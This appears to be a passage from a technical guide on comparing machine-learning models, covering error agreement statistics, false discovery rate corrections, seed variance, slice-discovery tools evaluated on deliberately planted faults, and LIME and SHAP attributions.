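A and B are both right or both wrong on 900 of the 1,000 instances, so the observed agreement is 0.90. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right with probability 0.88 × 0.86 and both wrong with probability 0.12 × 0.14, giving an expected agreement of 0.774. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56. It would be 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if the models were right and wrong on exactly the same instances. A and B share 80 errors, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

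Two models that were each 95% accurate and made unrelated errors would also agree about 90% of the time. Their complementarity score would be almost the same as for A and B, but their kappa would be 0.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give a simple interpretation of kappa for equally accurate models. A kappa of 0.56 is what we would see if one model copied the other's result 56% of the time and otherwise answered independently. Kappa has to be low when the models' accuracies differ a lot. If one model is 99% accurate and the other 60%, kappa can't exceed about 0.03, however similar they are in other ways.

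Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues measure the noise with a bootstrap, which recalculates kappa on many random samples of the instances, drawn with repeats. Even with 400 instances, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide. For A and B, it would run from roughly 0.48 to 0.64. When they rechecked published comparisons of vision models with people, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were not significant.

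### How similar language models' errors are

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even after the paper controlled for company.

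Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa but uses the probability each model gives each option.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

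*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a test in which 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. Across pairs of models, the correlation between errors on false claims averaged 0.25, where 0 would mean unrelated errors, and both models accepted 13% of the false claims. The researchers also read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method of doing this, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim, because that also depends on each model's accuracy.

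These studies use different measures and questions, so we can't tell from them whether models became more alike between 2025 and 2026. They show that agreement between two language models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their errors were independent. This also affects tools that use an LLM judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake.

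### Testing many slices

A tool that looks for slices where models A and B differ may test each of 50 slices. If the models don't differ on any of them, tests at the 5% level will still give 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 50 slices would need a p-value of 0.001 or less. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real differences. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed instead limiting the average share of reported differences that are false alarms.

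Their procedure first sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for the p-value in position k is k/m × q, where m is the number of tests and q is the false discovery rate that the user will accept. The user finds the last p-value at or below its threshold, then reports the finding it belongs to and every finding before it. Here is an example with five slices and q = 5%.

| Position | p-value | Threshold | Reported? |
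|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The second p-value is above its threshold, but the procedure still reports that slice because the third p-value is below its own. The tool would report four slices without correction and only one with Bonferroni.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and for some kinds of dependence. Slices often overlap (many snow photographs are also winter photographs), so a cautious user might prefer a stricter version that works for any kind of dependence. This version divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.5 for 50 slices. In both versions, m must be the number of slices the tool tested, even if it displays only the worst few.

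*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) compares every pair of language models with McNemar's test, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. Most differences remained significant, but those between models with nearly equal scores did not.

### When a tool selects instances by their errors

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a mistake that correcting for multiple testing cannot fix. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on photographs of "zebras with people". A tool that looks for errors might return only the 10% that the classifier got wrong. The user sees that these photographs all show zebras with people and wrongly concludes that the classifier's accuracy on such photographs is zero.

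If the tool returned 20 photographs and the classifier is wrong on 5% of photographs overall, the chance that all 20 are errors is about 1 in 10²⁶. That would pass any usual significance threshold, but the calculation assumes that nobody looked at the errors when choosing the group. Every symptom set violates this assumption because it is chosen using the errors.

To avoid this selection effect, the user can split the data, run the tool on one part, and write down a description, such as "zebras with people". She then finds *every* photograph in the other part that fits the description, including those the classifier gets right, and measures accuracy on them, which in this case would be about 90%. Whoever decides which photographs fit should not see the classifier's answers, or the selection effect could return.

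Splitting the data also makes it easier to correct for multiple testing. If the user searches 50 slices in the first part and tests three of them on the second, she only has to correct for three tests. But if she changes a slice's description after seeing its result on the second part, she needs new data to test it again.

*False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) describes how biologists sort cells into clusters by gene activity and then use the same data to test which genes differ between the clusters. Biologists call this reuse of data "double dipping", and it will make some genes seem to differ even if the clusters are meaningless.

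Splitting leaves less data for each step. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which a program searched for subgroups with unusual treatment effects among 1,000 people. When the effects were estimated from a fresh sample of 500 people, the 95% intervals contained the true effect at least 95% of the time, but the estimates were based on fewer people. One method, the lasso, did well even when it used the same data twice, so reusing data doesn't always cause errors, but a user can't easily tell in advance when it will.

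### Comparing a model with its retrained twin

All these checks treat A and B as finished models, but evaluators often want to know whether a change in the training recipe, such as new features or more data, made a difference. Training involves random choices, including the model's starting values and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. A retrained twin is a model trained with the same recipe but a different seed. Comparing A with its twin shows how much two models differ when only the seed changes.

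As with the medical-image classifiers described earlier, two models can give different answers on many instances even when their accuracies are almost the same. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the language model BERT that judge how two sentences are logically related. The large version was right and the medium-sized "base" version was wrong on 7% of instances, and the reverse was true on 4.5%. However, two base models that differed only in the seed for the final stage of training gave different answers on 8% of instances, while their accuracies differed by 0.1 points. The 4.5% may therefore partly reflect chance rather than weaknesses of the larger model.

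To separate real differences from noise, Zhong and colleagues trained 50 models of each size. They also made two mixed groups, each half small models and half large ones, so that any difference between the groups had to be chance. After subtracting this noise, they found that the large model was worse than the smallest on at least 4% of instances, although it was 10 percentage points more accurate overall. When they instead tested each instance separately and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, they found only 1.9% of instances where it was worse.

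Other researchers have measured how often twins agree:

- Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On classification tasks, two models gave the same answer between 68% and 98% of the time on average.
- van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared small language models trained from scratch with ten seeds per size. Kappa between twins was about 0.5. They calculated it from the answers themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.56 for A and B.

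Accuracy can also vary with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve accuracy with better training data. Then they retrained one model with only the seed changed. Accuracy with three seeds was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They estimate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect their largest effect, 6.3 points.

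A seed with a high score doesn't necessarily produce a better model, though, so picking the best seed is another case of the selection effect. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), image classifiers averaged 94.4% accuracy, and some seeds reached more than 95%. But when training was long enough, the seeds that did well on one half of the test data did hardly any better than average on the other half.

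Suppose A and B disagree on 10% of instances. If A and its twin disagree on 9%, most of the difference between A and B could be due to the seed. If the twins disagree on only 1%, the new recipe probably changed something. The user can also run the diagnostic tool on A and its twin. If it returns six findings for the twins and seven for A and B, those seven are weak evidence that the new recipe changed anything. This is a harder negative control than comparing A with an exact copy, because an exact copy produces no disagreements for the tool to misinterpret. It is better to use several twins, because a single twin could be an unusual run like the one that scored 68.7.

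A buyer who is only choosing between two finished models doesn't need a retrained twin, because she will use one of those exact models regardless of why they differ. Someone who wants to know what a company's new training method changed does need one, but usually can't retrain a commercial model. Running the same model twice on the same questions is a partial substitute, because it measures the randomness in the model's answers but not in its training.

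## Finding the inputs on which a model fails, and checking the finds against planted faults

The tests in the previous section need slices that are already defined, such as "snow". In a table, a tool can find candidate slices by going through the columns. Photographs rarely come with a column that records snow, so a tool has to find the slice in the images themselves. Researchers call this slice discovery.

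Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced a widely used method in *Domino*. Plumb and colleagues, who described the "zebras with people" mistake, built another, PlaneSpot. Both methods follow much the same steps.

### From photographs to a named group

The first step turns each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar photographs have similar vectors. Domino gets its vectors from CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions from the web. PlaneSpot uses the outputs of the second-to-last layer of the model under test, from which the last layer computes the model's answer.

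The second step shortens the vectors, because clustering is usually easier with fewer numbers. Domino keeps 128 numbers per image and PlaneSpot keeps two, so a user can plot PlaneSpot's vectors. In one of Plumb and colleagues' experiments, PlaneSpot found about 85% of planted faults with two or four numbers per image, but only 53% with 16.

The third step groups the photographs. Grouping by appearance alone could mix photographs that the model gets right with others that it gets wrong, so both methods also use the model's answers. Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clouds, and chooses the clouds that maximise

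Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

Here P(Sⱼ) is the share of photographs in group j. The other three terms measure how typical photograph i is of that group in its vector z, its correct label y and the model's answer ŷ. The user sets γ. If γ is zero, the groups depend only on appearance. If it is very large, they depend almost entirely on the combination of label and answer, so all the missed stop signs end up together whatever they look like.

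PlaneSpot handles one class at a time. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight, as a third number and then fits a mixture model. In 20 trial cases, it found 57% of the planted faults with a weight of zero and 95% with the best weight.

Next, PlaneSpot ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A group of 100 snow photographs with 40 errors scores 0.4 × 40 = 16, while a group of five photographs with five errors scores 1 × 5 = 5. Ranking by error rate alone would put the group of five first, though it is more likely to be a fluke.

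The last step is to name the group. PlaneSpot leaves this to a person, who looks at the photographs. Domino can name the group automatically, because CLIP turns text as well as images into vectors. It averages the vectors in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and returns the phrase, out of several thousand, whose vector is closest to the result. For a group of stop signs in snow, the subtraction should remove "stop sign" and leave "snow". On everyday photographs, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of fault, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%.

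Domino needs only the images, their labels and the model's answers, so it works on models that users can only query over the internet. PlaneSpot is not model-agnostic, because its first step uses the model's internal activations. The later steps need only outputs from the model, so a user could replace the activations with CLIP vectors, but PlaneSpot's published scores wouldn't apply to that version.

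### Planting faults in synthetic images

To measure how many faults such methods find, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a test suite in which they know all of a model's faults. Its images are simple drawings of squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in size, colour and texture. They train a neural network to detect whether an image contains a square.

To plant a fault such as "images with a square and a circle", the researchers mislabeled every training image that fit the description. The network learned to answer wrongly on that group, and those answers counted as errors because the test images kept their correct labels. The program that drew the images recorded every feature, so the researchers could check what each network had learned. Accuracy was about 99% outside the planted faults and close to zero inside them.

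They chose such a drastic method because milder ones often failed. When they mislabeled each image in the group with 50% probability, the networks learned all the intended faults in 36 of 50 cases. At 30% probability, this fell to 5 of 50. Leaving the group out of the training data never worked, because the networks still handled its images well enough.

Faults also need unambiguous descriptions. Suppose a detector fails on every photograph that shows snow or was taken at night. "Snow" and "night without snow" would describe its faults correctly, but so would "night" and "snow by day". A test that counted only the first pair as correct would give a lower score to a tool that returned the second. Plumb and colleagues therefore ensured that any two faults in a model differed in at least two features, as "snow by day" and "night without snow" do.

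### Precision, recall and the two discovery rates

A tool's group rarely matches a planted fault exactly, so the researchers need a rule for what counts as a find. If G is a group that the tool returns and F is a planted fault,

precision(G, F) = |G ∩ F| / |G|,

which is the share of the group's images that have the fault. A group belongs to a fault if its precision is at least 0.8. Recall is the share of the fault's images that the groups belonging to it cover between them:

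recall(F) = |(union of all G that belong to F) ∩ F| / |F|.

The tool has found the fault if recall is also at least 0.8. A group that belongs to no fault is a false discovery. The discovery rate and the false discovery rate follow from these counts as before.

Suppose engineers plant two faults in a stop-sign detector, and the test data contain 100 snow photographs and 50 night photographs, with no overlap. A tool returns four non-overlapping groups of images.

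| Group | Images | Snow | Night | Highest precision | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 0 | 0.90 | Snow |
| 2 | 40 | 34 | 0 | 0.85 | Snow |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 1.00 | Night |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 0.50 | Neither |

Groups 1 and 2 together cover 88 of the 100 snow photographs, so the tool has found the snow fault. Group 3 covers only 30 of the 50 night photographs, a recall of 0.6, so the night fault counts as missed. The discovery rate is 1/2, and the false discovery rate is 1/4.

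Group 4 counts as false because it mixes the two planted faults, even though 18 of its 20 photographs show one of them. That seems fair, since a user would struggle to name what the photographs have in common.

The results depend heavily on the thresholds. If both were 0.5 instead of 0.8, group 4 would belong to the night fault, the tool would have found both faults, and the false discovery rate would be zero.

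Measuring recall guards against conclusions that are too narrow. Plumb and colleagues cite an example from the Domino paper in which the planted fault was "people wearing glasses" but the tool returned only men wearing glasses. Every image in that group has the fault, so the group's precision is perfect, but a user could wrongly conclude that the model is biased against men.

### Results on drawings and on photographs

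Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on 100 networks, each with one to three planted faults. The methods were PlaneSpot, Domino, Spotlight, which searches the model's own vectors for regions with many errors, and Barlow, which trains a decision tree on vectors from a separate network. Each method could return up to ten groups.

They then repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large public dataset. The networks had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted faults affected groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". The researchers lowered both thresholds to 0.5 because this task is harder.

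| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

All four methods found far fewer faults on the photographs, even with the looser thresholds. It is not certain that PlaneSpot is better than Domino on photographs, because both have standard errors of 0.05. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a network had a single, broadly defined fault.

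The false discovery rates come from a favourable way of counting. Plumb and colleagues counted only as many groups from the top of each method's list as it needed to reach its discovery rate, so that a method wouldn't be penalised for returning extra groups. In the example above, the first two groups reach the discovery rate of 1/2, so the false discovery rate would be 0/2 instead of 1/4. They also left out networks on which a method found nothing. A user who doesn't know where to stop reading the list would probably meet more false groups than these figures suggest.

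The experiment also has no negative control, because every network had at least one fault. It would be useful to know what these methods return for a network without faults.

The researchers also ran each method with settings they had tuned on 20 other networks with known faults. During tuning, Domino's discovery rate ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on γ, and Barlow's ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 depending on tree depth. A user with a real model has no known faults to tune on and may well choose worse settings.

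Nobody can calculate a false discovery rate for photographs. The networks probably have natural faults as well as planted ones, so a group that matches no planted fault could be a correct find.

Planting faults also became less reliable as their number increased. The researchers kept a network only if its recall, here the share of target objects it detected, was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted group than outside it. Only 65 of 90 networks passed: 26 of 30 with one planted fault, 20 of 30 with two and 19 of 30 with three. This check is necessary because without it, the test would penalize a tool for missing faults that don't exist.

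### Why some faults are harder to find

On the drawings, all four methods had lower discovery rates when a network had more faults, mainly because they merged faults, as in group 4 of the example. Plumb and colleagues traced the images from the faults that each method missed. For PlaneSpot, 57% of these images were in groups that combined several faults, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. The researchers then examined ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases. In eight, the faults were clearly separate on its two-dimensional plot, so the error came from the clustering step, and a person looking at the plot might have done better.

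More specific faults were harder for every method except Spotlight to find. The researchers defined each fault by five to seven features. Most features take one of two values at random, so each extra feature roughly halves the number of images that fit. A fault with seven features therefore has about a quarter as many images as one with five, and a method can easily absorb a small cluster into a larger one.

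The kind of feature also affected how well the methods worked. All of them had trouble with faults that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Domino and Barlow were generally more sensitive to the kind of feature than PlaneSpot and Spotlight were. One possible reason is that a separate network may not record a detail that the model under test relies on.

With photographs, the number of faults and their specificity were hard to study separately. Networks with more planted faults were less likely to learn the specific ones, so the networks that passed the check had broader faults on average. Plumb and colleagues therefore trained new sets of networks in which only one factor varied, and both effects appeared again.

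An average score can also hide which faults a method misses. Spotlight found 88% of faults in the tuning cases with either of two settings, but the settings differed markedly in how well they found faults of different specificity. A user who expects rare failures should therefore test a tool on rare planted faults rather than rely on its overall score.

### Domino's test suite and precision-at-10

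Eyuboglu and colleagues had already built a test suite with 1,235 cases based on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three types of fault by changing the training data:

- A rare slice makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- A correlation slice goes against a pattern in the training data. If most bird pictures show sky, the model may see birds in empty skies.
- A noisy-label slice has wrong labels on up to 30% of its examples.

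They kept a trained model only if it did clearly worse on the slice than elsewhere. They also simulated some models by generating predictions directly, placing errors in the slice and scattering the remaining errors at random. The random scatter makes a second, unknown fault unlikely.

The researchers measured precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten highest-ranked images that are in the planted slice. The tool ranks images by how strongly they belong to the group, and if it returns several groups, only the best match counts. By their criterion, Domino identified 36% of the slices, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%.

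On correlation slices, however, Domino did worse than a simple baseline that grouped images by their correct label and the model's prediction. This makes sense because a model that relies on sky to detect birds will produce most of its false alarms on pictures of empty sky, so the false alarms already form the slice. New methods should have to beat this baseline.

Precision-at-10 doesn't penalise false alarms or measure recall. In the stop-sign example, group 3 would score 1.0 for the night fault although it misses 20 of the 50 photographs, and the tool could return a hundred useless groups without lowering its score. Extra groups can raise the score by chance. If a slice contains 20% of the test images, ten random images include two from it on average, but the best of 50 random groups of ten will include about five.

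*HiBug2* (2025) tags objects with attributes and searches for combinations of attributes on which a model fails. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model propose failures, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and then tests them. In a comparison on object detectors, precision-at-10 was 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.73 for GH-ESD.

But HiBug2 had returned 3,666 groups and the new method 102. An LLM judged 36% of HiBug2's groups to be related to a known failure, compared with 74% of the new method's. A user would therefore have to read about 2,300 irrelevant groups from HiBug2 and 27 from the new method, a far bigger difference than in the precision-at-10 scores. However, the same LLM had also proposed many of the new method's groups, so it may have favoured its own wording.

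Researchers still have a practical reason to use precision-at-10. The *GH-ESD* paper points out that a tool may split one failure into several groups or combine several failures into one group, so recall depends heavily on how researchers match groups to failures. SpotCheck's rule for combining groups deals with splitting, but it needs a label for every feature of every image.

### Newer methods and changing rankings

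In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) try to measure, without planted labels, whether a group of images is coherent. They link each image to its nearest neighbours, using vectors from a network such as CLIP. A group's manifold compactness is the number of links between its members, divided by its size. Their method, MCSD, searches for a group of limited size with large errors and many internal links. It is model-agnostic because it needs only the model's errors and an outside network, and it also works for tasks such as object detection.

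They compared MCSD with three older methods on dcbench, the public version of Domino's test suite, which has 886 cases. These are the precision-at-10 scores.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Spotlight | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weak evidence because compactness is part of what it maximises. The precision scores are more convincing. In case studies without planted faults, MCSD gave plausible results, such as returning photographs taken at night for a model that detects pedestrians and traffic lights.

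PlaneSpot, the best method on SpotCheck, ranks last here, perhaps partly because the type of fault is different. SpotCheck's networks learn to treat a mislabelled group differently from other images, so the internal vectors that PlaneSpot uses probably keep that group separate. A model that fails on a rare slice may never have learned to distinguish it from other images. The gap between PlaneSpot and Domino is 35 points on rare slices but only 10 on correlation slices, where the model does have to represent the misleading feature. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tried different vectors in their own method. The model's internal vectors did much worse than CLIP's overall, but the gap was far smaller on correlation slices.

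This doesn't explain why Spotlight beat Domino on the drawings and lost to it on the photographs, since the researchers planted both sets of faults by mislabelling. Plumb and colleagues found that CLIP was part of the reason. They suggest CLIP suits photographs better than drawings because it was trained mostly on images that look like photographs.

The method in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) is not model-agnostic. It works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then derive their answer from those concepts. The method estimates which concepts, if altered, would most change the model's wrong answers. It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts and names each cluster after the concepts that define it. The names therefore refer to concepts the model uses, whereas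 Domino's phrases come from a separate network.

Konforti and colleagues tested it on four datasets with two known weaknesses each. They trained two versions of each concept model, so each method has two precision-at-10 scores.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 0.78 and 0.83 | 0.72 and 0.62 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 and 0.84 | 0.63 and 0.64 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.86 |
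| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.95 and 1.00 | 0.44 and 0.41 |

These results are good, but a user needs a model of this kind and a fairly complete list of concepts. CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, so it is vulnerable to the selection effect described earlier. On Waterbirds, the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed on water, even though this group is one of its known weaknesses.

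Scores from different papers are hard to compare even if the dataset and the measure have the same names. On Waterbirds, the *GH-ESD* paper reports a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 on an ordinary network. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues avoided the validation images that come with the dataset. Those images contain many more birds on unusual backgrounds than the training data, which makes the weakness easier to find.

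In all five of these studies, the researchers' own method got the best overall score. Their methods may have improved on earlier work, but researchers also know their own method best and choose the test. *HiBug2* notes that the field has no standard evaluation process. Until there is one, a buyer should give more weight to comparisons by people who didn't build any of the tools.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

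Plumb and colleagues call this an open question, but their faults are clearly unusual in their severity. Accuracy on a planted group in SpotCheck is close to zero, while a real model may get 80% right on its weak group and 90% elsewhere. Few real datasets have wrong labels on every image of one kind, and the milder forms of mislabelling often produced no fault. The discovery rates on the drawings are therefore probably higher than they would be on real models.

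Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, planted all three of Domino's fault types in chest X-ray classifiers and ran a version of Domino on them. Their baseline was the share of all errors, without clustering, that came from the planted group. Using only the images, the tool scored 0.57 on the correlation fault, against a baseline of 0.47, and 0.62 on the rare fault, against a baseline of 0.30. On the noisy-label fault it scored 0.67, the same as the baseline, so clustering did not help.

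Their study also shows how a planted fault can suit a particular tool. The rare slice consisted of X-rays taken from the side, and the tool scored highest on it, 0.91, when it used only the technical data stored with each image, which include the direction of the X-ray. This version of the tool would have had little information for finding a fault that nobody had recorded.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, more often when the patient had an enlarged heart. A simplified version of Domino, which had no information about these marks, grouped the images by them and correctly measured the model's accuracy on each group. An analyst who knew about the lines but not the tag would have missed most of the difference in accuracy.

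The same researchers then applied the tool to 22,281 X-rays without added marks, forming the groups on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on another. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) analyses these X-rays in detail. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the tool's 15 groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images.

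This is good evidence that the differences in accuracy were not due to chance, but the groups were much harder to describe. Some matched recorded facts, such as the angle of the X-ray, while others matched nothing the researchers could identify. When they replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images, the differences in accuracy were similar but the groups had different characteristics. Four of the 15 groups were now linked to lung disease, compared with none before. The description of a failure therefore depends partly on the network that supplies the vectors.

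The worst group also needs careful interpretation, because its most distinctive feature was the model's own positive predictions, which the tool had used to form the group. The model predicted "enlarged heart" for nearly every image in the group and was right on 61%, roughly the share of those patients who had the condition. It is useful to know that the model's positive predictions for these images are often wrong, but that doesn't describe a type of patient or X-ray. Testing the tool on planted faults wouldn't have revealed this problem, because a planted fault always comes with a description.

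Another approach starts with natural failures and has people label them. For *GH-ESD*, Zhang and colleagues at Apple collected the errors made on about 12,000 images by four object detectors and one model that outlines objects. Three experts described 42 types of failure, such as rubbish containers that look like trucks, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding examples of them.

The failures in this dataset are real, but the dataset is partly artificial. The researchers replaced every error outside the 42 types with the correct answer, so a tool can't be penalized for finding a failure that the experts missed. It also doesn't have to separate the failures from the many unrelated errors that a real detector makes. The experts could describe only the failures they had noticed.

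## Testing feature attributions on models with planted faults

Feature attributions are meant to show which parts of an input matter to the model, which slice discovery doesn't do. Researchers can test attributions on planted faults too.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME takes these steps:

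1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. For a text, the parts are words.
2. It makes many copies of the photograph and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is more like the original.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from the patches still visible, using only a few patches so that a person can read the result.

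If f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) the formula's prediction and π(z) the copy's weight, LIME looks for the formula that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

Each patch's attribution is its coefficient in the formula. These attributions can't explain some model behaviour. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", a prediction that no single patch can explain.

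### The Shapley formula with two features

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let M be the number of features and f(S) the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. The attribution of feature i, called its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

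where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. This is the average change in the output when feature i joins, over all the orders in which the features could join. Two features can join in only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ · [f({1}) − f(∅)] + ½ · [f({1, 2}) − f({2})].

Suppose stop-sign detectors A and B are both 90% confident that a photograph shows a stop sign. The photograph contains a red sign and a white line across the road.

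| Features present | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sign only | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Line only | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For A, the sign's attribution is ½ · (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ · (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.25, and the line's is ½ · (0.60 − 0.10) + ½ · (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.55. For B, the same calculation gives 0.70 for the sign and 0.10 for the line. The detectors give the same answer, but A relies mostly on the line and B on the sign, so A will probably do worse on roads without a line.

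For each detector, the two attributions add up to 0.80, the difference between its output with both features and its output with neither. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have this property along with two others. The other two are that a missing feature gets zero, and that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

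This proof doesn't guarantee that the attributions will reveal a fault. For example, one model might output 1 only if two words are both present, and another might output 1 if either is present. When both words are present, each word's Shapley value is ½ in both models, so the attributions can't distinguish the two rules.

Calculating SHAP values also requires approximation. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other data, usually assuming that features are independent. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features have over a million. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version, therefore samples only some of the sets. It then fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approximate the Shapley values. Other versions, such as Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP, use a neural network's internals,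 so a published test of "SHAP" may not apply to Kernel SHAP.

### Two classifiers and a snowy background

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to compare two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was 94.0% accurate on test data. The second, trained on data from which the researchers had removed many misleading words, was 88.6% accurate. LIME showed that the first relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. On web pages collected separately, the first classifier was 57.3% accurate and the second 69.0%.

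People with no expertise in machine learning then saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages. A simpler method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, also helped them choose well, but LIME helped more.

Ribeiro and colleagues also planted a fault, by training a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME explanations and then with them. The number of students who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

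LIME probably helped students notice the snow, but some might have noticed it on a second look anyway, and no control group looked twice without explanations. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so it can't show whether explanations lower people's trust in classifiers generally.

### Which methods are model-agnostic

Much of the later evidence concerns methods that a user can't apply to a closed model. Many of these methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, and calculating a gradient normally requires access to the network's internals.

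| Method | Model-agnostic? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Yes | Remove random sets of features and fit a formula |
| Occlusion | Yes | Covers one area at a time and records the change in output |
| Gradient (or saliency), SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | No | Calculate gradients for the input or average them over altered copies |
| Guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT | No | Trace the output back through the network's layers |
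| TCAV | No | Measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with examples |
| Influence functions | No | Rank training examples by their effect on a prediction |

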